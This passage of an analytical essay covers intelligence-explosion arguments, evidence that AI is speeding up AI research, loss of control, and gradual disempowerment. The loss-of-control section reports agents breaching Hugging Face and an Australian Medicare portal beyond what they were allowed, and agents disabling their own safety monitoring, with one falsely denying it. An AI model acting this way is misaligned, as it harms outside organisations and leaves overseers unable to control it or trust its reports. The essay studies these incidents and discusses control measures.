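| Weak superhumanity, or speed | Very fast at many tasks, but unable to do everything a person can | Partly |
| Collective superintelligence | Up to 10,000 agents on one problem | Perhaps in mathematics |
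| Strong superhumanity, or quality | No clear example | No |
| Legg and Hutter's formula | No exact score for people or AI | Unknown |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | Training on trillions of words | Probably not |
| Every dimension that matters | Weak at judging research | No |
| Hassabis's Einstein Test | No reported pass | No |

Two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether AI has surpassed human intelligence, with one pointing to mathematics and the other to TASTE. Altman and Jackson's disagreement about whether the singularity had begun was much like this.

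Some of these standards are more relevant to Vinge's idea than others. He expected progress to speed up because people would no longer drive it. A system that solves any problem it is given, but chooses problems badly, would make science much faster but still leave people to decide what to study. On that reading, the weak results on research taste matter more than a high exam score. They are also the least reliable results in the table, because they come from small, recent tests that mostly measure agreement with people.

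## Would machines smarter than people set off a runaway?

I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity, but his prediction of an intelligence explosion depends only on its ability to design machines. AI companies now use AI for a growing share of that design work, which is probably speeding up progress at Anthropic and perhaps at other companies. The speed-up may or may not reinforce itself, and nobody can settle which by argument alone.

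### Good's argument, step by step

Good put the argument in two sentences. Written out, it has five steps:

1. People will build a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine can design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
4. The better machine can do the same, and each gain in ability makes the next gain easier or faster to reach.
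5. So machine intelligence leaves human intelligence far behind, at an increasing pace.

Step 3 is less secure than it looks, because Good compared his machine with the cleverest individual, while large teams design modern AI systems.

The conclusion depends mostly on step 4, which Good did not argue for. If each machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the latest machine after 49 generations is more than a hundred times as good as the first. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never reaches 22%, even though every machine designs a better one forever.

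The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument a more careful form in *The Singularity* (2010). He expected human-level AI to lead to AI more intelligent than any person (AI+), and then to AI as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse (AI++). He expected each step only if nothing prevented it, such as a disaster or a decision to stop. Chalmers allowed decades for each of the later steps, so his version doesn't require a sudden takeoff.

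Chalmers also stated the assumption that Good left out. His "proportionality thesis" holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine that is 10% more intelligent is only 5% better at design, the gains may shrink at every step, as in the second example above.

An AI agent can also get better at tasks without getting better at making improvements. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, separate the agent from its "improver", the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes to it. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, call it weak self-improvement when only the agent gets better, and expect it to bring diminishing returns. They find no deployed system that has convincingly achieved strong self-improvement, in which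 the ability to improve also grows.

The gains in small self-improvement experiments tend to level off quickly. In Self-Refine, a language model criticises and revises its own answers, and the gains stop after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, language models often make their answers worse by revising them. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), El Louadi used results like these to argue that sixty years had produced "exactly zero instances" of what Good described. But these results are weak evidence about AI companies, because Self-Refine changes neither the model nor its training, while a company changes both and has people to correct mistakes.

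### A model of the feedback loop

A simple formula shows what step 4 requires. Let A stand for the quality of AI, and suppose AI does all the research:

rate of increase of A = k × A^(1 + a − b)

The constant k sets the starting pace. The number a measures how strongly better AI speeds up research, so each doubling of A multiplies the speed of research by 2^a. The number b measures how much harder new ideas become, so each doubling multiplies the work needed for the next one by 2^b. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(b − a) times as long as the one before.

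Suppose the first doubling takes a year and b is 1, so each doubling takes twice as much work as the last. If a is 1.2, the improved AI does research 2.3 times as fast, and the next doubling takes only 0.87 times as long. The doubling times of 1 year, 0.87 years, 0.76 years and so on add up to 7.7 years, so the formula gives infinitely many doublings in that time. If a is 0.8, the improved AI does research only 1.74 times as fast, so each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last and there is no runaway.

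| Total improvement in AI | Time if a = 1.2 | Time if a = 1 | Time if a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold | 3.9 years | 5 years | 6.7 years |
| About 1,000-fold | 5.8 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| About 1,000,000-fold | 7.2 years | 20 years | 101 years |
| Infinite | 7.7 years | Never | Never |

The three cases look much alike for the first few years. Someone measuring progress with ordinary error could easily mistake one for another, although they lead to very different futures. Even in the last column, AI becomes 32 times better in under seven years.

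Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the formula to a 1995 theory of economic growth in which researchers get in one another's way and ideas become harder to find. In recent versions, A measures how efficiently AI uses computers. If efficiency doubles, the same data centre can run twice as many AI researchers, which then look for the next gain in efficiency.

In that version, a cannot be more than 1, because twice as many researchers do at most twice as much, and usually less. A runaway is still possible, but only if b is smaller than a. Ord points out that this is an explosion of labour, in which AI researchers become more numerous without having to become cleverer. He thinks this version may give a lower bound on what could happen, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

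### What would stop the first case

If a is 1.2, the twentieth doubling takes 26 days, the fortieth takes less than two days and the sixtieth takes about two and a half hours. But before an improvement can help with the next one, somebody has to have the idea and test it, the company has to build it into a new system, and the new system has to start doing research. Ord calls the length of this loop the *generation time*. The formula leaves it out, because it treats every improvement as taking effect immediately.

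Ord proves that the generation time, the length of each improvement loop, determines whether growth can reach infinity at a definite date. A finite number of loops produces a finite improvement, however large the gain from each. Infinite growth is possible only if the loops shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a limited period, as the doublings do in hyperbolic growth. If every loop takes at least a day, growth can be extremely fast but can never reach infinity.

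An AI agent can already rewrite the software that organises its own work within seconds, but that software is a small part of the system, so the gains soon run out. Better methods of training a model take months to develop and use. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. Ord considers it very unlikely that companies can cut all of these times to nearly zero.

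He thinks a more plausible explosion would go through several phases. AI would first progress at the pace of human research. Progress would then speed up as machines took over the work and shortened the research cycle, until they could shorten it no further. AI would then improve at a steady but much faster exponential rate, slowing as it neared some limit. That limit could come from the training data, the chips, the design of neural networks or the available energy, and it might be well below the highest intelligence that physics allows.

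A minimum generation time would add little safety, however. If each loop took a month and doubled the quality of AI, AI would improve 4,096-fold in a year. Ord similarly points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and never accelerated it further, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. People could lose track of such changes without any singularity in the mathematical sense, and this loss of understanding was Vinge's main concern.

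### Can thinking replace experiments?

AI researchers need computers to run experiments, and more thinking may not make up for a shortage of computers. Suppose a project takes six months of thinking and programming and six months of running experiments. If AI did the thinking and programming instantly, the project would still take six months, so research would go twice as fast. Greater intelligence would speed it up further only if it reduced the need for experiments.

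Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how serious this problem is. They estimated the *elasticity of substitution* between computing power and research labour, which measures how easily a company can substitute one for the other. If the elasticity is above 1, researchers can largely make up for scarce computers, for example by designing smaller experiments. An explosion then requires a to be greater than b, as in the simple model.

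If the elasticity is below 1, adding labour without adding computing power helps less and less. An explosion would then require a negative b, meaning that ideas become easier to find as AI improves. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

Their data contain only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They combined estimates of staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and computing power to see how the companies responded as computing became cheaper relative to staff. The companies used much more computing power per employee, which gave an elasticity of 2.58. On that estimate, a shortage of computing power need not prevent an explosion.

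They then allowed for the growing size of the leading models. Computing had become cheaper, but experiments on models close to the largest size needed so much more of it that their price rose faster than wages. When they counted large experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

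Neither estimate is reliable. For research computing, Whitfill and Wu had one reported figure, that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and year, which in effect assumed that the number of large experiments never changed and could badly distort the second result. The data also end before AI did much research. The important question now is whether AI can learn to predict the results of large experiments from small ones better than people do, since that would ease the bottleneck.

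### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, attacks the whole argument in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He thinks people who predict a long period of accelerating growth in intelligence need very good evidence, because few things grow that way for long. He finds the evidence from Good, Chalmers and Bostrom far too weak.

One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. He cites economists who estimated that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Density doubled about 21 times over the period they studied, so the number of researchers needed grew by only about 15% per doubling, which corresponds to a b of about 0.2. If AI followed the same pattern, a fairly weak feedback loop would be enough for a runaway. But it may not, and ideas in some other fields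 have become harder to find much more quickly.

Thorstad also observes that exponential growth in computing power has brought only steady, roughly linear improvement in tasks such as playing chess. But whether the improvement looks linear depends on the scale. Chess players usually measure strength with Elo ratings, which, as Ord explains, are logarithms of a more basic measure. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so steady growth in ratings is exponential growth in odds. Because neither scale is the true one, Thorstad can't use ratings to show that progress is slow, and believers in an explosion can't use an exponential curve to show that intelligence itself is growing exponentially.

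Thorstad also objects that some part of the research process will hold back the rest and that physical limits will end the growth. Whitfill and Wu's results leave the first possibility open. Almost everyone accepts the second, but a limit far above human ability would not prevent what Good predicted. Thorstad therefore shows that Good was not justified in writing "unquestionably", but his objections do not make an explosion unlikely.

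### Where AI researchers disagree

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 AI researchers to be interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 25 agreed. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

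Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected AI to become very good at programming first and to take over research gradually after that. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven mentioned computing power as a possible limit. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from coming up with good ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. One doctoral student said that nobody can recognise a paradigm-shifting idea in advance, which makes it hard to train a model to produce one.

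Researchers at AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. Sceptics replied that companies depend on investors and have reasons to exaggerate. One academic feared that people would think anyone who raised the subject was "a bit of a crackpot". The companies also tend to attract people who already believe in rapid progress, so agreement among their staff is weaker evidence than it looks.

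The study can't show how common these opinions are. The participants were not a random sample, and ten came through personal recommendations and a training programme for AI safety researchers. One person devised the categories for sorting the answers, and Anthropic's model Claude did some of the sorting. The interviews also predate most of the evidence companies have published.

One practical disagreement was about secrecy. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, half expected companies that built AI capable of research to keep it to themselves, and a fifth expected them to release it. If the first group is right, outsiders will have to rely on what the companies choose to publish to judge whether a runaway has begun.

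### Evidence from OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August the company's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person in the research organisation worked. This figure measures effort, so a night an agent spends on a hopeless approach counts as much as a night spent on one that succeeds.

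OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that in October, agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

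Suppose research consisted entirely of two-to-four-hour tasks, and checking the agents' work took no time. If agents did 46% of the tasks, people would need 54% of the time to do the rest, so research would go about 1.85 times as fast. At the March rate, it would go 1.3 times as fast. The real effect could be smaller, because people must find and fix the failures. It could also be larger, because agents make it easy to try experiments that nobody would otherwise have run.

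That would be a large gain, but it is little evidence for or against a runaway. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so this rate can't double twice more. It also covers only tasks that people chose to give to agents. OpenAI reported in September that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output and that people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. If agents end up doing everything except this planning, the pace of planning may limit the pace of everything else.

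### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The best evidence of acceleration comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's estimate that, on a combined index of benchmarks, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

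METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more over the next year. But the estimated acceleration falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models, and much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers.

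Outsiders can't check the most important part of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that the assessment appeared shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. A company about to sell shares benefits from a report of accelerating progress. However, METR took no payment from Anthropic and disclosed both the redactions and its own doubts.

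Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the result implies a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) attributes progress partly to larger training runs and partly to better methods. If training runs grow at the old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easy ideas are found first, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold effect.

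The squaring step assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, which lies between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. A smaller increase would be enough if labour could easily replace experiments, but no increase would be enough if labour could not replace them at all. METR's finding is therefore some evidence against that most severe version of the bottleneck. The tenfold figure is a rough guess that depends on the chosen formula.

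Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lambert (2026) had argued in March, in *Lossy self-improvement*, that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a fast takeoff. METR's estimate is compatible with either view, because a single near-doubling of the pace could be the start of a continuing acceleration or a step up to a new steady rate.

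The present acceleration is especially hard to interpret because people still do part of the work, and progress can speed up simply because AI is taking over their tasks. This is Ord's second phase, which ends when AI has taken over all of them. Only then would the simple model apply, and a could still be smaller than b. A laboratory heading for a runaway might therefore publish much the same figures in 2026 as one heading for a faster but steady pace.

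Longer records would help, but they could not prove that a runaway was coming. If AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, its growth would be faster than exponential, yet that pattern could continue forever without reaching infinity. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. If those times stop falling while AI does more and more of the research, the companies are probably approaching the limit on how fast the loop can run.

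## What would it mean to lose control of AI?

People could lose control of AI in a runaway or at today's pace of progress. Control covers at least five abilities: understanding a system, predicting it, directing it, stopping it and managing without it. People can lose any one of these without losing the others.

### Five abilities

- *Understanding* a system means knowing why it does what it does. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. They could still predict its effects, choose the dose, end the treatment or use another painkiller.
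- *Predicting* it means knowing what it will do next. A casino knows how its card-shuffling machine works, can set it, can switch it off and can have dealers shuffle by hand, but nobody can say what order the cards will come out in.
- *Directing* it means getting it to do what people want. If a thermostat jams at 25 degrees, the owner knows what is wrong and how warm the house will get. The owner can also turn the heating off and light a fire, but can't choose the temperature.
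- *Stopping* it means being able to end what it is doing. Engineers understood the Space Shuttle's solid-fuel boosters, knew when they would burn out and steered them by swivelling the nozzles. Many other rockets fly without such boosters. But once they were lit, nobody could shut them down short of blowing them up.
- *Managing without* it means being able to do without what it provides. A hospital ventilator is well understood, predictable and adjustable, and a nurse could switch it off in a second, but the patient would die.

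None of these things is intelligent, so people can lose each of the five abilities to something unintelligent. Greater intelligence doesn't guarantee a loss either. A program could outdo everyone at intellectual work but only answer questions. It could explain its answers well, tell users what it is about to do, follow instructions and have an off switch, and people could still do all of its work themselves, more slowly. Vinge would reply that people couldn't follow such a mind's reasons. Sometimes they couldn't, but pupils often understand a proof that they would never have found.

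Intelligence makes some losses of control more likely. A cleverer system can find more ways around an obstacle, and people hand over more work to a system that does it well. In December 2026, Sanders quoted Altman on a related point, that things people can't understand "may also be harder for us to control".

The abilities also affect one another. Kurzweil called it an illusion that people have a hand on the plug. People may be able to pull the plug but depend on the system too much to do so, in which case they can stop it only in a technical sense.

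### Active and passive loss of control

In *active* loss of control, a system acts against people's efforts to direct it, for example by hiding what it is doing, disabling the software that monitors it or resisting shutdown. Researchers who study catastrophic risks usually reserve the term for cases in which regaining control would be extremely difficult or impossible. A misbehaving program that someone notices and switches off doesn't qualify. To escape control, a system would need the ability, a tendency to use it, and an opportunity. An agent with no internet access and no permission to run programs has little opportunity, however capable it is.

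In *passive* loss of control, people stop directing a system that doesn't resist them, because they defer to it, can't understand it or can't do without it. Suppose an insurance company's AI recommends whether to pay each claim. Staff can overrule it, but accepting a recommendation takes one click and overruling it takes a page of explanation. After a few years, staff rarely overrule it and newer staff have never assessed a claim themselves, even though the company's rules still put people in charge.

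Some evidence suggests that people who rely on AI can leave its mistakes uncorrected and lose their own skills. In one experiment, 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort. After several months of working with AI, one group of clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. Neither result shows that a whole profession would lose its skills, but both effects appeared quickly.

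Active loss of control mainly threatens people's ability to direct and stop an AI system. Passive loss usually begins when people can no longer understand the system or manage without it. They then stop directing it because they have no basis for disagreeing with it.

### What happened at OpenAI in 2026

The evidence on active loss of control changed a great deal in 2026, mostly because OpenAI began publishing cases of its agents misbehaving. By 16 October it had published 19, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. It is hard to infer from this count how common such behaviour is, because nobody outside the company knows how many cases it missed or how many tasks its agents completed without trouble. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Anthropic and Meta have also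 disclosed incidents in which models under evaluation accessed real organisations.

OpenAI had reduced the safeguards on the models that attacked Hugging Face so that it could test their full hacking ability. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the models also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure, and that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI failed to direct the models or predict what they would do, but it could still stop them.

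Another agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the government did not find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Whether an AI is under control can depend on which group is meant. OpenAI had again failed to direct its agent, but the Australian government was in a worse position because it could not have asked anyone to stop an agent it didn't know about.

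Two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October come closest to active loss of control. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. So it had failed to direct these agents and did not understand them. People are also unlikely to stop an agent if its monitoring no longer warns them. Even so, OpenAI found out what had happened and kept control of the agents.

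Persistence is hard to deal with because customers want it. An agent has to keep going after an error message to finish a long task, but one that never gives up may treat a security barrier as just another error. In September OpenAI delayed a model called GPT-6.1 Astra for roughly this reason. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

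OpenAI also paused work on its most capable models twice. In August it announced that it had stopped some reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes this pause to the Hugging Face incident and early signs that its Astra model might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation. It followed the discovery that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that the company's strongest models continually test the barriers meant to contain them.

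Both pauses showed that OpenAI could stop its own research when it chose to. They applied to models in development, not to products customers were already using, so they did not test whether anyone could manage without AI.

### Thirty-five seconds to stop

OpenAI had also had trouble stopping its models quickly. *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter* (Olivier, 2026) mentions a case in which an alert did not lead to the expected stop. OpenAI responded with a central system that tracks every job in which a model produces output on its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The models also stop if the system breaks down.

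The 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to stop the job. Under the procedures described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), automated monitoring should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they must pause the job immediately. Together these steps could take up to an hour, about a hundred times as long as the stop itself. OpenAI may have shortened them since August, but a faster switch would save less than 35 seconds.

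Under the procedure, staff pause a job if they can't explain an alert, rather than waiting until they understand what the model is doing. This is sensible because monitoring can mislead them. Fortune points out that a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out as it works, doesn't always reflect its real goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to hide their intentions in this way.

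Prediction is harder to improve. OpenAI wants to write a *safety case*, a structured argument from evidence that an activity is safe enough, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Aviation and nuclear power already use such arguments. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings new complexity. An aircraft maker can draw on long experience with similar aircraft, but a laboratory training its most capable model yet has to predict behaviour that earlier models may never have shown.

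### Gradual disempowerment

All these measures assume that the danger is an AI that does something its makers didn't want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control of its future even without such an AI. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people some of what they want, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but also because these systems have always needed human work and thought. People rarely notice how much that need protects them, because they have never lived without it.

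The economy is the simplest case. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the United States, and pay for labour has made up about 60% of national output for more than a century. Farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee because people can pay for it, which they can do mainly because they earn wages. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, workers moved to others. If AI could do nearly all of those other tasks too, wages would shrink, and companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want.

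States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials, which has given rulers a reason to educate their populations and share power with them. A government that doesn't rely on taxpayers can more easily ignore them, as some states that live on oil revenue do. Even a dictator must worry that soldiers and police will refuse orders. A government with automated security forces would have less to fear from mutiny or revolt.

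Culture depends on people because ideas have needed human minds to spread. Some harmful ideas spread anyway, but an ideology that destroyed its followers would eventually run out of them. If AI systems wrote, passed on and responded to most of the world's material, a harmful idea could keep spreading without benefiting any person.

Kulveit and colleagues think competition will push people to give up these protections. A company that requires a human to approve every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't, and governments will face similar pressure from other governments. The process can begin before AI is good enough to replace workers, because people have less reason to train for a job they expect AI to take.

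One system could in principle correct another. For example, governments could tax AI companies and give the money to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would only move the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens who once funded the state would now depend on it for their income, so it would have power over them and no longer need them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence the government meant to restrain them.

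They distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose influence, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure basic necessities. Suppose people receive all income at the start, and their income then grows by 2% a year while the economy grows by 15%, the rate in the extreme scenario from Anthropic's institute. After twenty years people would be almost 50% richer, but their share of all income would have fallen to about 9%. Most people might welcome those years, but when land or energy became scarce, they would be bidding against buyers whose combined income was about ten times theirs.

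The drift can happen without any machine rebelling, while every AI system "successfully follows the local specification of its goals". It also doesn't require superintelligence, because a machine can replace a person if it does the job about as well for less money.

### Replies to the argument

History doesn't fit the argument neatly. Slaveholding societies depended heavily on the labour of enslaved people and treated them appallingly, so being needed doesn't guarantee that a society will serve you. It isn't always necessary either, since rich countries spend enormous sums on pensioners, whose labour the economy mostly does without, and Norway has lived partly on oil for decades and remains a democracy. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners vote, have working relatives and are supported by workers who expect to grow old, and that Norway was a democracy before it found oil. These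 are good answers, but they also suggest that laws and habits can outlast the conditions that produced them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario leaves out how people would react. He says it includes every feedback that makes matters worse and none that would slow them down. Societies argue about new technologies, form movements against them and sometimes change direction. Borrowing an image from the historian Alex Roland, he says that a technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. He therefore expects serious conflict over AI rather than a gradual change that meets little resistance.

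Jedlička adds that people respond to what they believe is coming, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by people expecting a technological singularity, whether or not one ever arrives.

The events of 2026 partly support him. Jacob Coxon's accusation against the AI companies drew huge attention, and OpenAI delayed a product over safety. But people were reacting to definite events, such as a break-in at a named company. As *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) observes, gradual loss of control has no single culprit or defining event. When the insurance staff stop overruling their software, people have no particular event to protest.

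AI may also not replace people as completely as the argument requires. If a few essential jobs still needed people, those workers could keep considerable bargaining power, as dockers and train drivers have. Nordhaus's data, which predate today's AI, showed only a very slow shift of income towards the owners of capital. People could also live on income from shares in AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues cite a warning about this from the writer Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy owned much of the country's wealth when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

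The argument makes a good case that replacing human labour would remove a protection that laws and elections may not fully make up for. The claim that this loss would be permanent is much less convincing, because it requires every way of reversing the loss to fail, including elections, strikes, revolts and conflicts between states.

### Limits on AI and the right to stop it

In December 2026, Altman proposed a limit on how far AI outgrows people, and he wants governments to impose it. Sanders reports that Altman also wants limits on "how fast and how far" recursive self-improvement may go. He was not very confident that a company could "push the button" on full self-improvement without something going wrong for people. He considers these limits more important than letting the public use new models before companies use them for automated research. He doesn't expect the restriction to last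 forever, because he thinks people will get smarter too.

Altman has not said how a regulator would measure the gap between AI and people, which is difficult when the same system is far ahead at mathematics and behind at judging research. The limits would also have to bind his rivals, and Vinge thought competition would defeat any ban. In September Altman raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause at a staff meeting, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that agreement might be hard to reach. A month earlier, when OpenAI announced its first pause and a monitoring system that adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI paused anyway, though only for two weeks, so competition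 doesn't rule out every delay.

Microsoft has concentrated on how a model should behave. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). The draft requires models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. The second requirement targets the kind of persistence that troubled OpenAI. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a written rule does not ensure that a model will follow it. The company plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

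Altman's limits would help with one cause of passive loss of control. If AI stayed within human understanding, people could follow what it was doing and object. A slower pace would give schools, courts and regulators more time to adapt. But people might still defer to a system they could understand, or come to depend on it completely. The limits would not stop AI from replacing workers, since it can do that without being much more intelligent than they are.

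Microsoft's rule does even less about passive loss of control, because it covers only whether the machine will stop when ordered to. A hospital that had lost the staff and skills to work without its AI could not safely order it to stop. The rule might increase dependence, since people will entrust more to a model that reliably obeys. An earlier Microsoft policy paper set a broader goal, that those who design and operate machines should "remain accountable to everyone else". That accountability would give the public some say over how far companies and governments hand decisions to AI, but the draft code's rules for models can't secure it.

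Measures against passive loss of control would have to apply to institutions. An employer could occasionally switch off its AI for a day to find out what its staff can still do without it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical ones, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation in important work. They admit that these measures would sacrifice some of the benefits of AI, and that the greater the sacrifice, the harder companies and countries would try to get around them. They therefore expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps.

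## How much does society already depend on software?

Most of the evidence on how much society already depends on software comes from accidents. No country has deliberately switched off the software that runs its hospitals, banks and airports to test this dependence, but some accidents have come close.

Software dominance has five parts. *Extent* is how much of what a society does runs on software. *Replaceability* is how easily people can switch to another program or do the work some other way. *Concentration* is how few suppliers provide the software. *Understanding* is how well anyone knows why the software behaves as it does. *Authority* is how much weight people give its output, especially when someone disputes it.

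How widely a society uses software doesn't determine how hard that software is to replace or how much authority it has. Nearly every new washing machine runs software, but many companies make these machines, and a household whose machine breaks can go to a launderette. A speed camera runs very little software, yet a driver who disputes its reading will usually lose.

### Eating the world

In the best-known claim about how much society depends on software, Marc Andreessen wrote in *Why Software Is Eating the World* (2011) that software was coming to run major industries "from movies to agriculture to national defense". Chiefmartec's *Why Software Is Eating Marketing* (2011) quoted the passage the next day. Andreessen had co-founded Netscape, an early web browser company, and by then ran a venture capital firm with stakes in Facebook, Twitter and Skype. He wanted to persuade readers that the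 rising value of such companies was not another bubble.

Andreessen was mostly right about the direction, but he was asking who would make money from software, not what would happen if it stopped. Nobody has a good measure of how much would stop with it. The closest is a count of *workloads*, the separate jobs that organisations' computers do. TechTarget's *The big three grab two-thirds of $107B cloud market in Q3* cites an estimate by the research firm Omdia that 36% of workloads in 2025 ran in the *cloud*, on computers that customers rent over the internet, and an equal share ran on organisations' own premises. The estimate covers only work that computers already do, so it is little help in judging how much of a hospital's work would continue without them.

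Market concentration is easier to measure. According to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), Amazon, Microsoft and Google received 63% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, up from 61% two years earlier. Total quarterly spending grew from $68 billion to $107 billion over those two years, so the three companies' combined sales rose from about $41 billion to $67 billion. Their share was still 63% in the following quarter, judging by the figures in TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*.

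CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, which also uses Synergy's data, gives a combined share of 67%. A four-point rise in half a year would be surprising after such slow growth, and the two figures may count different kinds of spending.

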